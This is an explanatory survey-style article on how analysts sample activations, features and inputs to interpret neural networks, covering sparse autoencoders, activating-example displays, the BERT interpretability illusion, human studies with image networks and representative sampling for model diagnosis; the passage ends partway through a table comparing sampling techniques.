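# Interactive sampling of model activations and data for interpreting neural networks

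## Why analysts work from samples

In interactive sampling, analysts study a neural network by examining a small selection of its internal activity and using what they find to choose the next selection. A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph, into an output through a series of layers, each of which does simple arithmetic on the numbers from the layer before. These intermediate numbers are the main evidence about how the network arrives at its output, but there are far more of them than anyone could read. Analysts therefore read only a sample, and their conclusions depend a good deal on which numbers it includes.

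Tools for this kind of reading predate today's language models. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (Hohman, Kahng and colleagues, 2018) surveyed early examples, including ActiVis, a system for Facebook's engineers that showed a network's activations on single inputs next to its activations on groups of inputs.

### The basic terms

A unit is any part of a network that an analyst studies, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given input. The most obvious unit is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple function to the result. In image networks, analysts often study a channel instead, which is a grid of neurons that detect the same pattern at different places in the image.

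A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its units produces one activation per token. Suppose a model reads "I will recieve the parcel on Monday", and one unit outputs 7.2 at "recieve" and 0 everywhere else. Real activations look much like this. From this sentence alone, the analyst can't tell whether the unit responds to verbs, deliveries or bad spelling. The analyst searches a large body of text for other activating examples (inputs, or pieces of inputs, on which the unit is active) and finds "freind" and "adress". Together, the examples suggest the explanation "misspelled English words". An explanation is a short text, written by a person or a language model, that describes what a unit responds to. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses these same misspellings to illustrate a typo unit, alongside another unit that responds to "integral", "derivative"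 and "algebra".

Neurons often respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. A common hypothesis is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and gives each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons' activations. A direction meant to stand for a single concept is called a feature.

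Researchers usually find features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a few active features out of many thousands. It takes the list x of activations at one point in the model and computes

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), then x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

The W's and b's are learned numbers, and σ sets weak or negative values to zero. The list f(x) has one entry per feature. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x from the active directions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a release of SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models, starts from the training loss ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises the number of active features, and λ sets the balance. The target is between 10 and 150 active features at a time. If the typo unit is a feature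 of this sort, then at "recieve" the list f(x) is almost all zeros, with 7.2 in the typo feature's entry.

A projection is a two-dimensional map of high-dimensional points, made by a method such as t-SNE or UMAP that is designed to keep neighbouring points close together. Bricken and colleagues used UMAP to map 4,096 features extracted from a layer of 512 neurons, together with 512 features from a smaller SAE. The typo feature would be one dot on such a map, perhaps close to features for slang or informal writing.

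Researchers again disagree about whether to study neurons or features. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, observe that few current tools build on neurons, but argue that the case against neurons was overstated. By their measure, a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Analysts need to sample either way, because there are more neurons and more features than a person can inspect.

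### How much there is to read

*Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis* (Mehta, Portillo and colleagues, 2020) gives an example using VGG-16, an image classifier with about 34 million learned parameters, and CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Ten training experiments produce 350 GB of activations. The raw images take up roughly 0.18 GB, so each experiment produces about 190 times the volume of its input. For a network that classifies galaxies, the ratio is about 2,900 to one per image. ActiVis dealt with this growth by limiting how many layers users could view.

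Those networks are small. Google DeepMind's announcement *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports that producing its suite of SAEs required storing about 110 petabytes of data, some 300,000 times the CIFAR-10 figure.

Analysts' attention is scarcer than disk space, though. Kim and colleagues put the typical SAE at 16,384 to 262,144 features, each with dozens of activating examples. For one layer of one model, reading 20 examples per feature at five seconds each, which is fast for text one has to understand, would take about 455 hours with the smaller SAE and about 7,300 hours, or three and a half working years, with the larger. In earlier SAE studies, researchers typically inspected around a hundred features by hand. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, conclude that the bottleneck has moved from learning features to finding out which features have been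 learned.

### What there is to sample

An analyst can sample inputs, units, or the activations of one unit. These are separate decisions, and a single experiment often makes all of them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is a good illustration:

| What was sampled | The choice |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Two separate sets of articles, about 500,000 tokens each, for writing explanations and for testing them |
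| Units | For each SAE, the 100 features whose removal did the most damage, and 100 active features at random |
| Activations of one unit | For writing an explanation, up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quarter of the nonzero activations, ranked by strength |

An explanation in that experiment therefore rested on at most thirty snippets.

Making one of these choices carefully does not make up for a poor choice in another. If the inputs are well-edited newspaper articles, the typo feature will hardly ever fire, so selecting carefully among its activations will not help. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) shows how much the share of active features can vary between models. To collect about 250 active features, the experimenters drew 300 at random for one language model, Pythia, and 2,000 for another, Apertus. They counted a feature as active if its strongest activation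 anywhere in the chosen texts passed a threshold, set separately for each model. A feature that does not pass may still be active on other texts.

Three sampling methods recur throughout this work. Uniform sampling gives every item the same chance of selection. Stratified sampling divides the items into groups and draws from each, so that no group is missed. Top-k sampling takes the k items that score highest on some measure, usually activation strength. For the typo feature, a uniform sample would contain almost only tokens with zero activation, while a top-k sample would contain the most blatant misspellings. A sample stratified by activation strength would also include tokens that activate the feature weakly. Some of those might be correctly spelled surnames, which would be a reason to revise the explanation.

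### How easily a sample misses a rare case

The main risk of reading a sample is that the interesting case is not in it. If a behaviour occurs in a share p of inputs, one uniform draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws all miss it with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If a behaviour occurs in one input per thousand, the chance that a random sample of 500 inputs contains no examples of it is 0.999^500, or about 61%. To reduce that chance to 5%, the analyst needs n draws such that (1 − p)^n = 0.05, where p is the behaviour's frequency. Solving for n gives ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is 2,995 draws in this case. For small p, n is close to 3/p.

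| Share of inputs with the behaviour | Chance that 500 draws miss it | Draws for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the analyst always recognises the behaviour. If the analyst notices it only half the time, this halves the effective p, and the number of draws needed rises from 2,995 to 5,990. One sighting is also weak evidence of a pattern, and a 95% chance of at least ten sightings requires about 15,700 draws.

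Mehta and colleagues ran into the problem with MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Their network misclassified 107 of the 10,000 test images. A uniform sample of 500 should contain about five of those errors, but theirs contained only one, a result with a probability of roughly 3%. Even a typical sample would have been inadequate, because people who debug a classifier want to know what goes wrong for each digit separately. If the 107 errors were spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit would have about 11, and a sample of 500 would contain no errors for a given digit about 58% of the time.

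The same calculation applies to units. If one in a thousand of an SAE's features is of a certain kind, an analyst who inspects a hundred random features has about a 90% chance of seeing none of that kind.

Stratified sampling can capture rare cases when analysts can define the group in advance. For example, if the test images have correct labels, an analyst can easily group the misclassified ones and draw fifty of them. Top-k sampling works when the rare cases rank highest on some score. Neither method helps much with a behaviour that nobody has thought to look for.

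### The interactive loop

In interactive sampling the tool shows a sample, the analyst judges it, and the judgement changes the next sample. The judgement may be a label, a search, a marked region on a map or just a click. In DECODE, for instance, each label retrains a classifier that helps to rank what the analyst sees next. (Much of the best evidence on how well software can guess an analyst's aim from such signals comes from ordinary data visualization and not from model internals.)

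Suppose the analyst has found one instance of a one-in-a-thousand behaviour, and the tool can retrieve similar inputs among which the behaviour occurs one time in ten. By the arithmetic above, 29 more draws, instead of 2,995, then give a 95% chance of another instance. This gain depends on how the tool measures similarity, and the loop does not help find the first instance sooner. Once judgements steer the selection, the share of typos on the screen no longer estimates the share in the data, as it would under uniform sampling, and an analyst with a wrong idea may keep receiving examples that fit it.

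A fixed display avoids that trouble by showing everyone the same thing. Neuronpedia, a public website, gives each feature a page with explanations, scores and activating examples, so two people can easily check each other's interpretations. But Kim and colleagues point out that such pages offer little guidance on which of the thousands of features to open.

In fully automated interpretation, one language model reads the activating examples and writes the explanation, and another, or sometimes the same one, tests whether the explanation predicts where the unit fires. Kim and colleagues object that this is circular. No true explanation exists to compare against, so a mistake that both models share can go unnoticed. The objection is reasonable, but it is weaker when the test uses the unit's real behaviour. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents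 run experiments on neurons and describe them. A judge model given only the description could distinguish passages that fire the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. However, random text is easy to rule out. For the typo feature, text full of slang would be a harder and more informative comparison.

A newer method doesn't need activating examples. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one model to describe a single list of activations in words and another to rebuild the list from that description. The first model learns to write descriptions that let the second rebuild the list accurately. The method produces a description for each point in the input where it is applied, so a long document can produce thousands, and someone still has to choose which to read.

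Automated interpretation still requires decisions about what to sample, but makes them easier to overlook. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, the model that wrote the explanations received the ten sentences on which each feature fired most strongly, but some features fired on fewer than ten sentences in the texts.

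## What a handful of examples can say about one unit

People and language models write explanations of a unit from the ten sentences on which it fires most strongly, but these explanations claim more than the sentences support. An explanation such as "misspelled English words" implies that the unit fires when, and only when, the text contains a misspelling. The explanation is too narrow if the unit also fires on other things, too broad if the unit doesn't fire on some misspellings, and it can be both. Activating examples can reveal that an explanation is too narrow, but no number of them can reveal that it is too broad, because only inputs on which the unit doesn't fire would show this.

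### Four displays of one invented unit

An analyst can look at a unit's strongest activating examples, examples from each band of activation strength, random activating examples, or non-activating examples for contrast. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a unit in a language model is active on 1,000 snippets from a large body of text, at strengths between 0 and 10.

| Activation strength | Snippets | What they are about |
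|---|---|---|
| 7.5 to 10 | 20 | Volcanic eruptions |
| 5 to 7.5 | 80 | Volcanic eruptions (40); wildfires and riots breaking out (40) |
| 2.5 to 5 | 300 | Outbreaks of war, disease and protest |
| 0 to 2.5 | 600 | Bursts of laughter or applause, sudden rashes (400); no visible pattern (200) |

An analyst who reads the twelve strongest snippets sees twelve eruptions and writes "volcanic eruptions". That describes the peak accurately but fits only 60 of the 1,000 snippets. Strong activations matter more to the network, which is a reasonable argument for giving them more weight. An SAE feature adds nine times as much of its direction to the reconstruction at an activation of 9 as at 1. Even with snippets weighted by strength, volcanoes account for only about 17% of the unit's total activation, assuming every snippet sits at the midpoint of its band.

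If the analyst instead reads three snippets from each band, the display ranges from eruptions through riots and epidemics to applause, with perhaps one snippet that fits nothing. The analyst would probably write "sudden outbreaks, above all volcanic eruptions", which is a better description than any other display of activating examples leads to. However, the display misrepresents frequency, because a quarter of it comes from 2% of the snippets.

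"Bands" can also mean groups of equal size, which give a rather different display. If the analyst ranks the 1,000 snippets by strength and cuts the list into quarters of 250, the top quarter also includes many snippets about wars and epidemics. Three draws from that quarter contain no volcano 44% of the time. Twelve draws from the full 1,000 contain no volcano 48% of the time, so bands by rank are little more than a steadier version of random sampling. The difference between the two kinds of band is easy to miss when a tool is described only as showing examples from several bands.

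A random display of twelve would typically include about five snippets on laughter, applause or rashes, three or four on war, disease or protest, two or three with no visible pattern, and at most one on volcanoes. The analyst might label the unit "things that start suddenly" or conclude that it has no clear meaning. But the analyst could make an unbiased estimate of proportions from this display, for instance that a fifth of the activations fit no pattern.

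Nobody could guess the unit's meaning from non-activating examples alone. Twelve random ones, about cookery or football, would rule out none of the explanations so far, but near misses can rule some out. If the unit outputs 0 on "The extinct volcano is popular with hikers", then "volcanoes" is too broad. If it also outputs 0 on "The war dragged on for years" and "Prices crept up over the decade", then neither war nor growth is enough, and suddenness starts to look essential.

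| Display | What it can support | What it can refute | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | What drives the unit hardest | An explanation that does not fit the peak | Everything below the peak |
| Examples from each band of strength | That one explanation holds at every strength | An explanation that fits only the peak | How common each kind of input is |
| Random activating examples | What the unit usually responds to | "Most activations concern this topic" | Rare, strong activations |
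| Non-activating examples | Where the explanation's boundary lies | "The unit fires whenever this topic comes up" | What the unit does respond to |

### How much the choice changes an explanation

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of this choice on more than 500 SAE features. For each feature, Llama 3.1 70B read 32-token activating snippets (40 snippets in the standard set-up) and wrote an explanation. A scorer then had to use that explanation to distinguish 100 activating snippets (ten from each tenth of the ranked activations) from 100 non-activating ones.

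They scored the explanations in several ways. In detection, the scorer model judges whether a whole snippet activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a snippet with certain tokens marked and judges whether the feature fires on those tokens. For the embedding score, a much smaller model measures how similar each snippet is to the explanation. Guessing scores about 0.5 on all three. The medians were as follows:

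| Examples behind the explanation | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest examples | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Random activating examples | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Equal numbers from bands by rank | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Baseline: a random explanation | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Random and banded examples scored almost the same, as one would expect when each band holds the same number of snippets. Both scored slightly higher than the strongest examples on fuzzing and detection. Going from 10 examples to 40 raised the fuzzing score by 0.03, about as much as switching from the strongest examples to random ones. Scores differed far more between features. With banded examples, the middle half of the fuzzing scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.87.

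The strongest examples did best on the embedding score. That result deserves less weight because the embedding score agreed poorly with human raters. Their ratings of 81 explanations, judged against snippets, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.59 with detection and only 0.32 with embedding.

The scoring rule favours broad sampling because the test snippets come from the full range of activation strengths. Explanations written from the strongest examples were better at recognising non-activating text, but their accuracy fell faster as activations weakened. A test using only strong activations would have missed this weakness, and Paulo and colleagues criticise earlier evaluations for that limitation.

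Average scores can hide how much the choice of examples matters for a single feature. One feature fires most strongly on the word "buffer". When shown its strongest examples, the explainer model wrote an explanation about things that separate or protect, which scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. When shown examples from the whole range of activations, it wrote one that also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and the scores rose to 0.95 and 0.93. The feature seems to respond to the spelling at least as much as to the meaning.

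The other feature concerns food. Given the broad sample, a jumble of weak activations, the model produced a vague description about words near prepositions and articles, which scored 0.57 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, barely better than guessing. Given the strongest examples, it correctly described passages about meals and leftovers, and that description scored 0.89 on both. An analyst who saw only one of the two displays would have misread one of these features, with nothing in the display to reveal the mistake. Showing the strongest examples next to a random sample takes little extra effort and would have caught both errors.

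Researchers still commonly explain a feature mainly from the examples that activate it most strongly. *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) compared two widely used explanation methods, one based on the top five examples and the other on the top 20. Its own method, which writes explanations as structured patterns instead of free text, uses the top ten. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) used the top 16.

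Scores do not always reveal the resulting errors, because different scoring methods miss different faults. As Boggust and colleagues point out, a test in which a model writes new activating text from an explanation gives low scores to explanations that are too broad, but not to those that are slightly too narrow. The explanation "volcanic eruptions" would score very well for the invented unit, since any new sentence about an eruption would make the unit fire. A test in which a model picks the known examples that match the explanation has the opposite bias, and would show that "volcanic eruptions" is too narrow if the known examples included weakly activating ones.

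### Inputs that ought to activate the unit

Testing whether an explanation is too broad requires inputs that fit it, collected without first checking whether the unit fires. Paulo and colleagues note that most features are active in less than 0.1% of the data, so the random non-activating snippets used in a test seldom contain even the right word. Such a test can't distinguish a feature that fires on "bank" everywhere from one that fires on "bank" only in financial news. They suggest taking the contrasting snippets from text that activates features with similar directions, because those snippets are likely to be near misses.

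Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 snippets that activate a feature, including the ten strongest, and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it. The procedure doesn't use a written explanation of the feature, so a badly worded explanation can't cause a low score.

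Most features did well, but a clear-looking set of examples did not guarantee that a feature would fire on new ones. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 fired on no more than half of the new snippets, and 23 fired on no more than a fifth. The 82 are only about 6%, but the tested features were a favourable selection. The researchers began with 10,000 features from an SAE with about a million, and kept only the 2,061 that yielded enough examples and still fired on shortened versions of them.

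To check whether the language model had simply written poor snippets, human annotators compared them with each feature's real examples, without knowing where each snippet came from. They rated 79% of the snippets that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the snippets that did activate it. A person reading the examples would therefore have expected most of the failed snippets to activate the feature.

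One known cause is the training penalty on active features. When a text about algebra could activate both a "mathematics" feature and an "algebra" feature, the penalty favours silencing the more general one. The examples of the "mathematics" feature still all concern mathematics, so a reader can't tell from them that algebra is missing. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider, which counts against the hope that larger SAEs will be easier to read.

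Writing custom inputs also lets an investigator choose between rival explanations. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes an AI agent that proposes several hypotheses about a feature and then tests them on prompts designed to separate them. Its explanations were better than those a model writes in one attempt from a fixed set of examples. For the invented unit, such an agent could test "volcanic eruptions" against "sudden outbreaks" by writing one sentence about an extinct volcano and another about a riot.

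### One neuron, three apparent meanings

All of these displays depend on the text their examples come from. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this dependence can be badly misleading. They studied BERT, an early language model from Google, whose final layer summarises a sentence in 768 numbers, one per neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through the model and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a neuron most strongly.

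In any one dataset, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly would have justified a confident explanation of it, but the explanation would have been different for each dataset. Among questions from the website Quora, these sentences asked about the meaning of songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, they described historical events and opened with a date. In a collection of novels, they described characters taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of pockets and briefcases.

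Two annotators then checked whether such patterns were real by judging each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons but in only 14% of the random draws, so the patterns were not simply imaginary. Across the collections, they found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the lists of top examples for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of all 768 neurons. These examples were as coherent as those for individual neurons, even though nobody had reason to think the directions were meaningful. A shared topic among a unit's strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the unit to represent that topic.

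The geometry of BERT's summaries explains much of this. BERT gives similar sentences similar summaries, so the summaries form clusters. Top-activating sentences are the most extreme points in some direction, so they often come from one cluster. These sentences have a good deal in common, but the direction doesn't necessarily represent what they share. Each of the four collections also occupies its own region, and a simple classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its summary alone. The most extreme cluster in a given direction therefore changes with the collection.

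Bolukbasi and colleagues considered two other possible causes of the illusion. One was that a few unusual sentences dominated the lists. The most atypical 1% of the Quora questions filled 48% of the top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric appeared in the lists of 56 neurons. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most atypical 10%. The other was that annotators differed in how readily they saw patterns. One annotator reported an average of 0.56 patterns per set of sentences, and another reported 1.6.

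Some regularities did hold in all four collections. For 915 common tokens, the researchers tested whether each became steadily more or less frequent from the weakest fifth of a neuron's activations to the strongest. Between 23% and 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend in any single collection, against 1.7% expected by chance. In all four collections, 1.9% of pairs did, which is far more than chance would produce across all four but only about one in fourteen of the trends found in a single collection.

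These results concern neurons and summaries of whole sentences. Explanations of SAE features may be more reliable, because training pushes each feature towards a single concept. In either case, repeating the display on a second, quite different body of text is an easy way to check whether the explanation still holds.

### Whether people learn from examples

In most of the work above, a language model reads the examples. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers in Tübingen tested people instead, using image networks. They wanted to measure what the 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* calls the usefulness of an explanation, which is the share of predictions people get right with the explanation minus the share they get right without it.

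Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, studied channels in Inception V1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s. Participants saw nine reference images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it least, and chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. The references were photographs in some trials and synthetic images in others. Synthetic images are made by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels until the channel responds strongly. Researchers had hoped they would isolate what a unit responds to, without the incidental background of a real photograph.

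With synthetic references, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, where chance was 50%. With natural photographs, they chose correctly 92% of the time and answered almost four seconds faster. Without any references they did little better than chance, so the photographs raised accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points. Experts did no better than lay people, and it made little difference whether the researchers picked the channels at random or chose ones that looked easy to interpret.

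A second experiment varied how many images participants saw. With nine strongly and nine weakly activating images, accuracy was 91% for photographs and 72% for synthetic images. With one strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, it fell to 73% and 64% (65% in the paper's abstract). Both the extra examples and the contrast helped, especially with photographs, and three participants said without being asked that the weakly activating images had been important to their decisions. This contrast is harder to provide for SAE features. A channel's lowest activations can be meaningful, but a feature outputs exactly 0 on almost all text, so there is no "least activating" text to show.

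Participants' impressions were a poor guide to how much they had learned. Their ratings of how intuitive the synthetic images seemed varied widely and were neutral on average, even though participants performed well above chance with such images. After the experiment, the ratings had risen significantly for only one of three channels. Confidence was more informative, since participants were certain more often with photographs, which did help them more. The researchers were often surprised when participants got a difficult channel right, and could not say how the participants had done it. High accuracy in this task shows that people can match images, but not that they could write a correct explanation.

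### Harder questions and less extreme images

Matching whole images doesn't show whether a person knows which part of an image activates the unit. Photographs that show a dog's eye usually show the rest of the dog too, so a person can match them perfectly without knowing whether the unit responds to eyes or to faces. To test for this knowledge, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a different part of each with a square of uniform colour. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more strongly. If they had learned from the reference images what activates the unit, they would know which square covered it.

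Participants learned rather little from the references. Without any, they were right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67% (68% in the abstract), and photographs, mixtures of the two, and photographs blurred everywhere except the crucial patch gave 66% to 67%. Simple rules that ignore the references would do nearly as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object stays visible would score 63%, as would choosing the copy whose square hides the plainer patch. The weak results do not seem to come from carelessness, because the two lead researchers took the test and scored only one to six points higher.

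The gain from examples shrank from about 40 points in the matching task to about 7 here. Examples helped people recognise the kind of image that activates a unit much more than they helped them identify what in the image was responsible. The two tasks differ in other ways, and a square of fixed size can't always cover exactly the part that matters, but the comparison is still a reason to be cautious about explanations that name a cause.

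Two years later, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, asked whether larger and newer networks are easier to interpret. They used the matching task again to test 767 units from nine models, with more than 1,900 participants. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from about one million to 400 million images. Neither larger models nor larger training sets made the units easier to interpret. With photographs as references, accuracy was around 80% for all the models, and the most recent designs did slightly worse than GoogLeNet (also called Inception V1), the oldest.

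The more important result for sampling came from using less extreme test images. Until then, participants had always chosen between the most extreme photographs available. For two of the models, the researchers kept the references the same but drew the test images from the 99th, 95th and 85th percentiles of activation. Accuracy dropped sharply even at the 99th percentile, and with synthetic references it fell almost to chance.

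An image at the 99th percentile still activates the unit strongly, since only about 10,000 images in a collection of a million activate it more. Yet the reference images, which came from the very top, no longer helped much. Units that were easy with extreme images were not always easy with milder ones, so an analyst can't identify trustworthy explanations by picking the units whose top examples look clearest.

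The harder test might be unfair if a unit responds to one thing at its peak and to something else below it. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for signs of this in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth hump, with no separate cluster of strong responses. That makes a sudden change of meaning less likely, although the invented unit above could also have a smooth distribution. Either way, the practical result for an analyst is that seeing the top images did not prepare people for the images just below them.

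The human experiments used old image networks, so their exact percentages should not be applied to features in language models. But the pattern agrees with what Paulo and colleagues found in text, where explanations from the strongest examples lost accuracy fastest on weak activations. More recent tests often still use the easy design. *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy* (2026), for example, took the 48 strongest and 48 weakest images for each channel and used alternate ranks as references and test images, so both came from the same extremes.

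### Testing more units or testing each one harder

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with human participants would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Automated measures are one alternative. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers measures of how clear a unit's examples are and whether they mix several meanings, and compares these measures with human perception in user studies. The measures depend only on the examples used, so a unit with clear top images would score well however it behaves at lower activations.

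Another option is to allocate human effort more carefully. A pilot study in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) collected human judgements on 80 neurons of the image model DINOv2, then simulated smaller experiments by discarding some of the data. Estimates of the average score varied by ±0.014 when they used 30 fully tested neurons, and by ±0.028 when they used more neurons but only three trials on a single image for each. With 60 neurons, the variation fell to ±0.006.

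That last figure is optimistic, because any 60 neurons out of 80 will resemble the full 80. Based on the spread among these neurons, the figure would be about ±0.013 for 60 neurons from a network with thousands, and about ±0.018 for 30. Thirty well-tested neurons would still give a steadier average than the design with three trials each. But this average describes the network, so an analyst who needs to rely on one particular unit still has to test that unit on more than its strongest examples.

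## Choosing inputs that stand for a whole data set

Diagnosing a whole model requires a different kind of sample than explaining one unit does. The analyst needs a set of inputs small enough to store and inspect that gives roughly the same answers about the model as the full data set would. People call such a set representative, but the word can also mean that a sample has about the same proportions as the whole, as in statistics, or that an example is typical, as in everyday use. Neither of these meanings suits diagnosis very well, because much of diagnosis concerns a model's mistakes, which are rare and often involve atypical inputs.

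### Typical inputs and borderline inputs

Mehta and colleagues divide inputs into exemplars, which a classifier places firmly in one class, and outliers, which lie near a decision boundary, where two classes look about equally likely. (Elsewhere, "outlier" usually means an isolated point, which a borderline image need not be.) They plotted the test images of two data sets with t-SNE and saw that most misclassified images lay at the edges of the groups. A sample for diagnosis should therefore contain plenty of borderline images. Uncertainty sampling, in which a tool next shows the items a classifier is least sure about, is based on the same reasoning.

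There is some evidence that people, too, need more than typical cases. *SAMOSA* (2025) describes a pilot study by Been Kim and colleagues (2016), in which participants classified items most accurately after seeing both typical examples and examples that the typical ones represented poorly. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) cites older work by Doyle and colleagues, who found that examples near a class boundary were often more informative than the examples most similar to the case in question. *What Makes a Good Example?* (2026) compared the examples people chose themselves with those chosen by several selection rules. Rules based on representativeness, with or without diversity, matched people's choices better than rules based only on typicality or only on diversity. None of these experiments involved diagnosing a network.

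### Three questions about a model

To judge a sample, Mehta and colleagues collected the questions developers ask when debugging image classifiers and reduced them to three families. Each question concerns one layer of the network and a group of images, such as all the 4s the network got wrong.

| Question | Measure of accuracy | Perfect score | Score if the sample has no image from the group |
|---|---|---|---|
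| Which K neurons are most active? | Precision: the share of the sample's top K that are in the true top K | 1 | 0 |
| What is each neuron's average activation? | Cosine distance between the sample's averages and the true ones | 0 | 1 |
| How often is each neuron the most active? | Jensen–Shannon distance between the two distributions | 0 | 1 |

For lists of averages A and B, the cosine distance is 1 − A·B / (‖A‖‖B‖). It compares the pattern of the averages but ignores their overall size, so a sample whose averages were all twice too high would still get a perfect score. The Jensen–Shannon distance between distributions p and q is

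√[(D(p‖m) + D(q‖m)) / 2],

where m is the average of p and q, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. Used alone, D can be infinite when some neuron is never the most active, and averaging p and q first avoids this.

The final score is an average over every combination of layer, class and outcome (correct or incorrect), which gives errors a lot of weight. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, six layers, ten digits and two outcomes make 120 combinations, and half of them concern the 107 test images that the network misclassified. A sample with only one error contains no errors for nine of the ten digits, so its average precision cannot exceed 0.55.

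### Ranking images by how borderline they are

The method has four steps:

1. Run every image through the network and keep the activations of the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. This gives 84 numbers per image for the MNIST network.
2. Fit a simpler model to these numbers that gives each image a probability of belonging to each class.
3. Within each class A, sort the images by the ratio P(A|x) / P(not A|x), which is high for exemplars and close to 1 on the boundary between two classes.
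4. Take a share j of the sample from the low end of each list, and the remaining 1 − j from the high end.

Mehta and colleagues tried two kinds of model in the second step. A max-margin classifier learns from the correct labels and places its boundaries to make the gap between classes as wide as possible. A Gaussian mixture represents the images as overlapping bell-shaped clusters and requires only the number of classes.

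Suppose a network classifies ten images as the digit 4, and the analyst wants to sample four of them with j = 0.75. The method takes three images from the low end and one from the high end.

| Image | P(4\|x) | Ratio | True digit | In the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 99 | 4 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.98 | 49 | 4 | |
| 3 | 0.97 | 32 | 4 | |
| 4 | 0.95 | 19 | 4 | |
| 5 | 0.93 | 13 | 9 | |
| 6 | 0.90 | 9 | 4 | |
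| 7 | 0.80 | 4 | 4 | |
| 8 | 0.70 | 2.3 | 9 | Yes |
| 9 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 4 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.1 | 9 | Yes |

The sample contains two of the three errors, compared with an average of 1.2 for a uniform sample of four. It misses image 5, a confident mistake, and would miss it for any value of j, because a sample of four can include only images from the top four and bottom four of the list. This method will tend to leave out confident mistakes, which may well be the ones a developer most wants to know about.

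The method also saves only a limited amount of computation, because its first step needs the last-layer activations of every image, and the network must compute all the earlier layers to get them. The analyst saves only the storage for those earlier activations and the time it takes to query them.

### Eight techniques compared

The comparison used two small networks. One classified MNIST digits, and the other classified galaxies in the Galaxy Zoo2 catalogue as edge-on or face-on. Each technique selected about 5% of the test images, except the boundary tree, which determines its own sample size.

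| Technique | How it chooses | MNIST errors in the sample (107 in all) | Galaxy Zoo2 errors in the sample (21 in all) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Equal chance for every image | 1 of 500 | 1 of 106 |
| Grid | Equal numbers from 32 cells of a compressed last layer | 9 of 496 | 0 of 108 |
| Stratified by confusion matrix | From each pairing of true and predicted class, in proportion to its size | 11 of 505 | 1 of 106 |
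| Visualization-aware | Points that keep a plot faithful | 8 of 500 | 4 (total unclear) |
| Boundary tree | Images that trace the class boundaries | 72 of 270 | 8 of 52 |
| Gaussian mixture, round clouds | Both ends of each ranked list | 11 of 511 | 0 of 108 |
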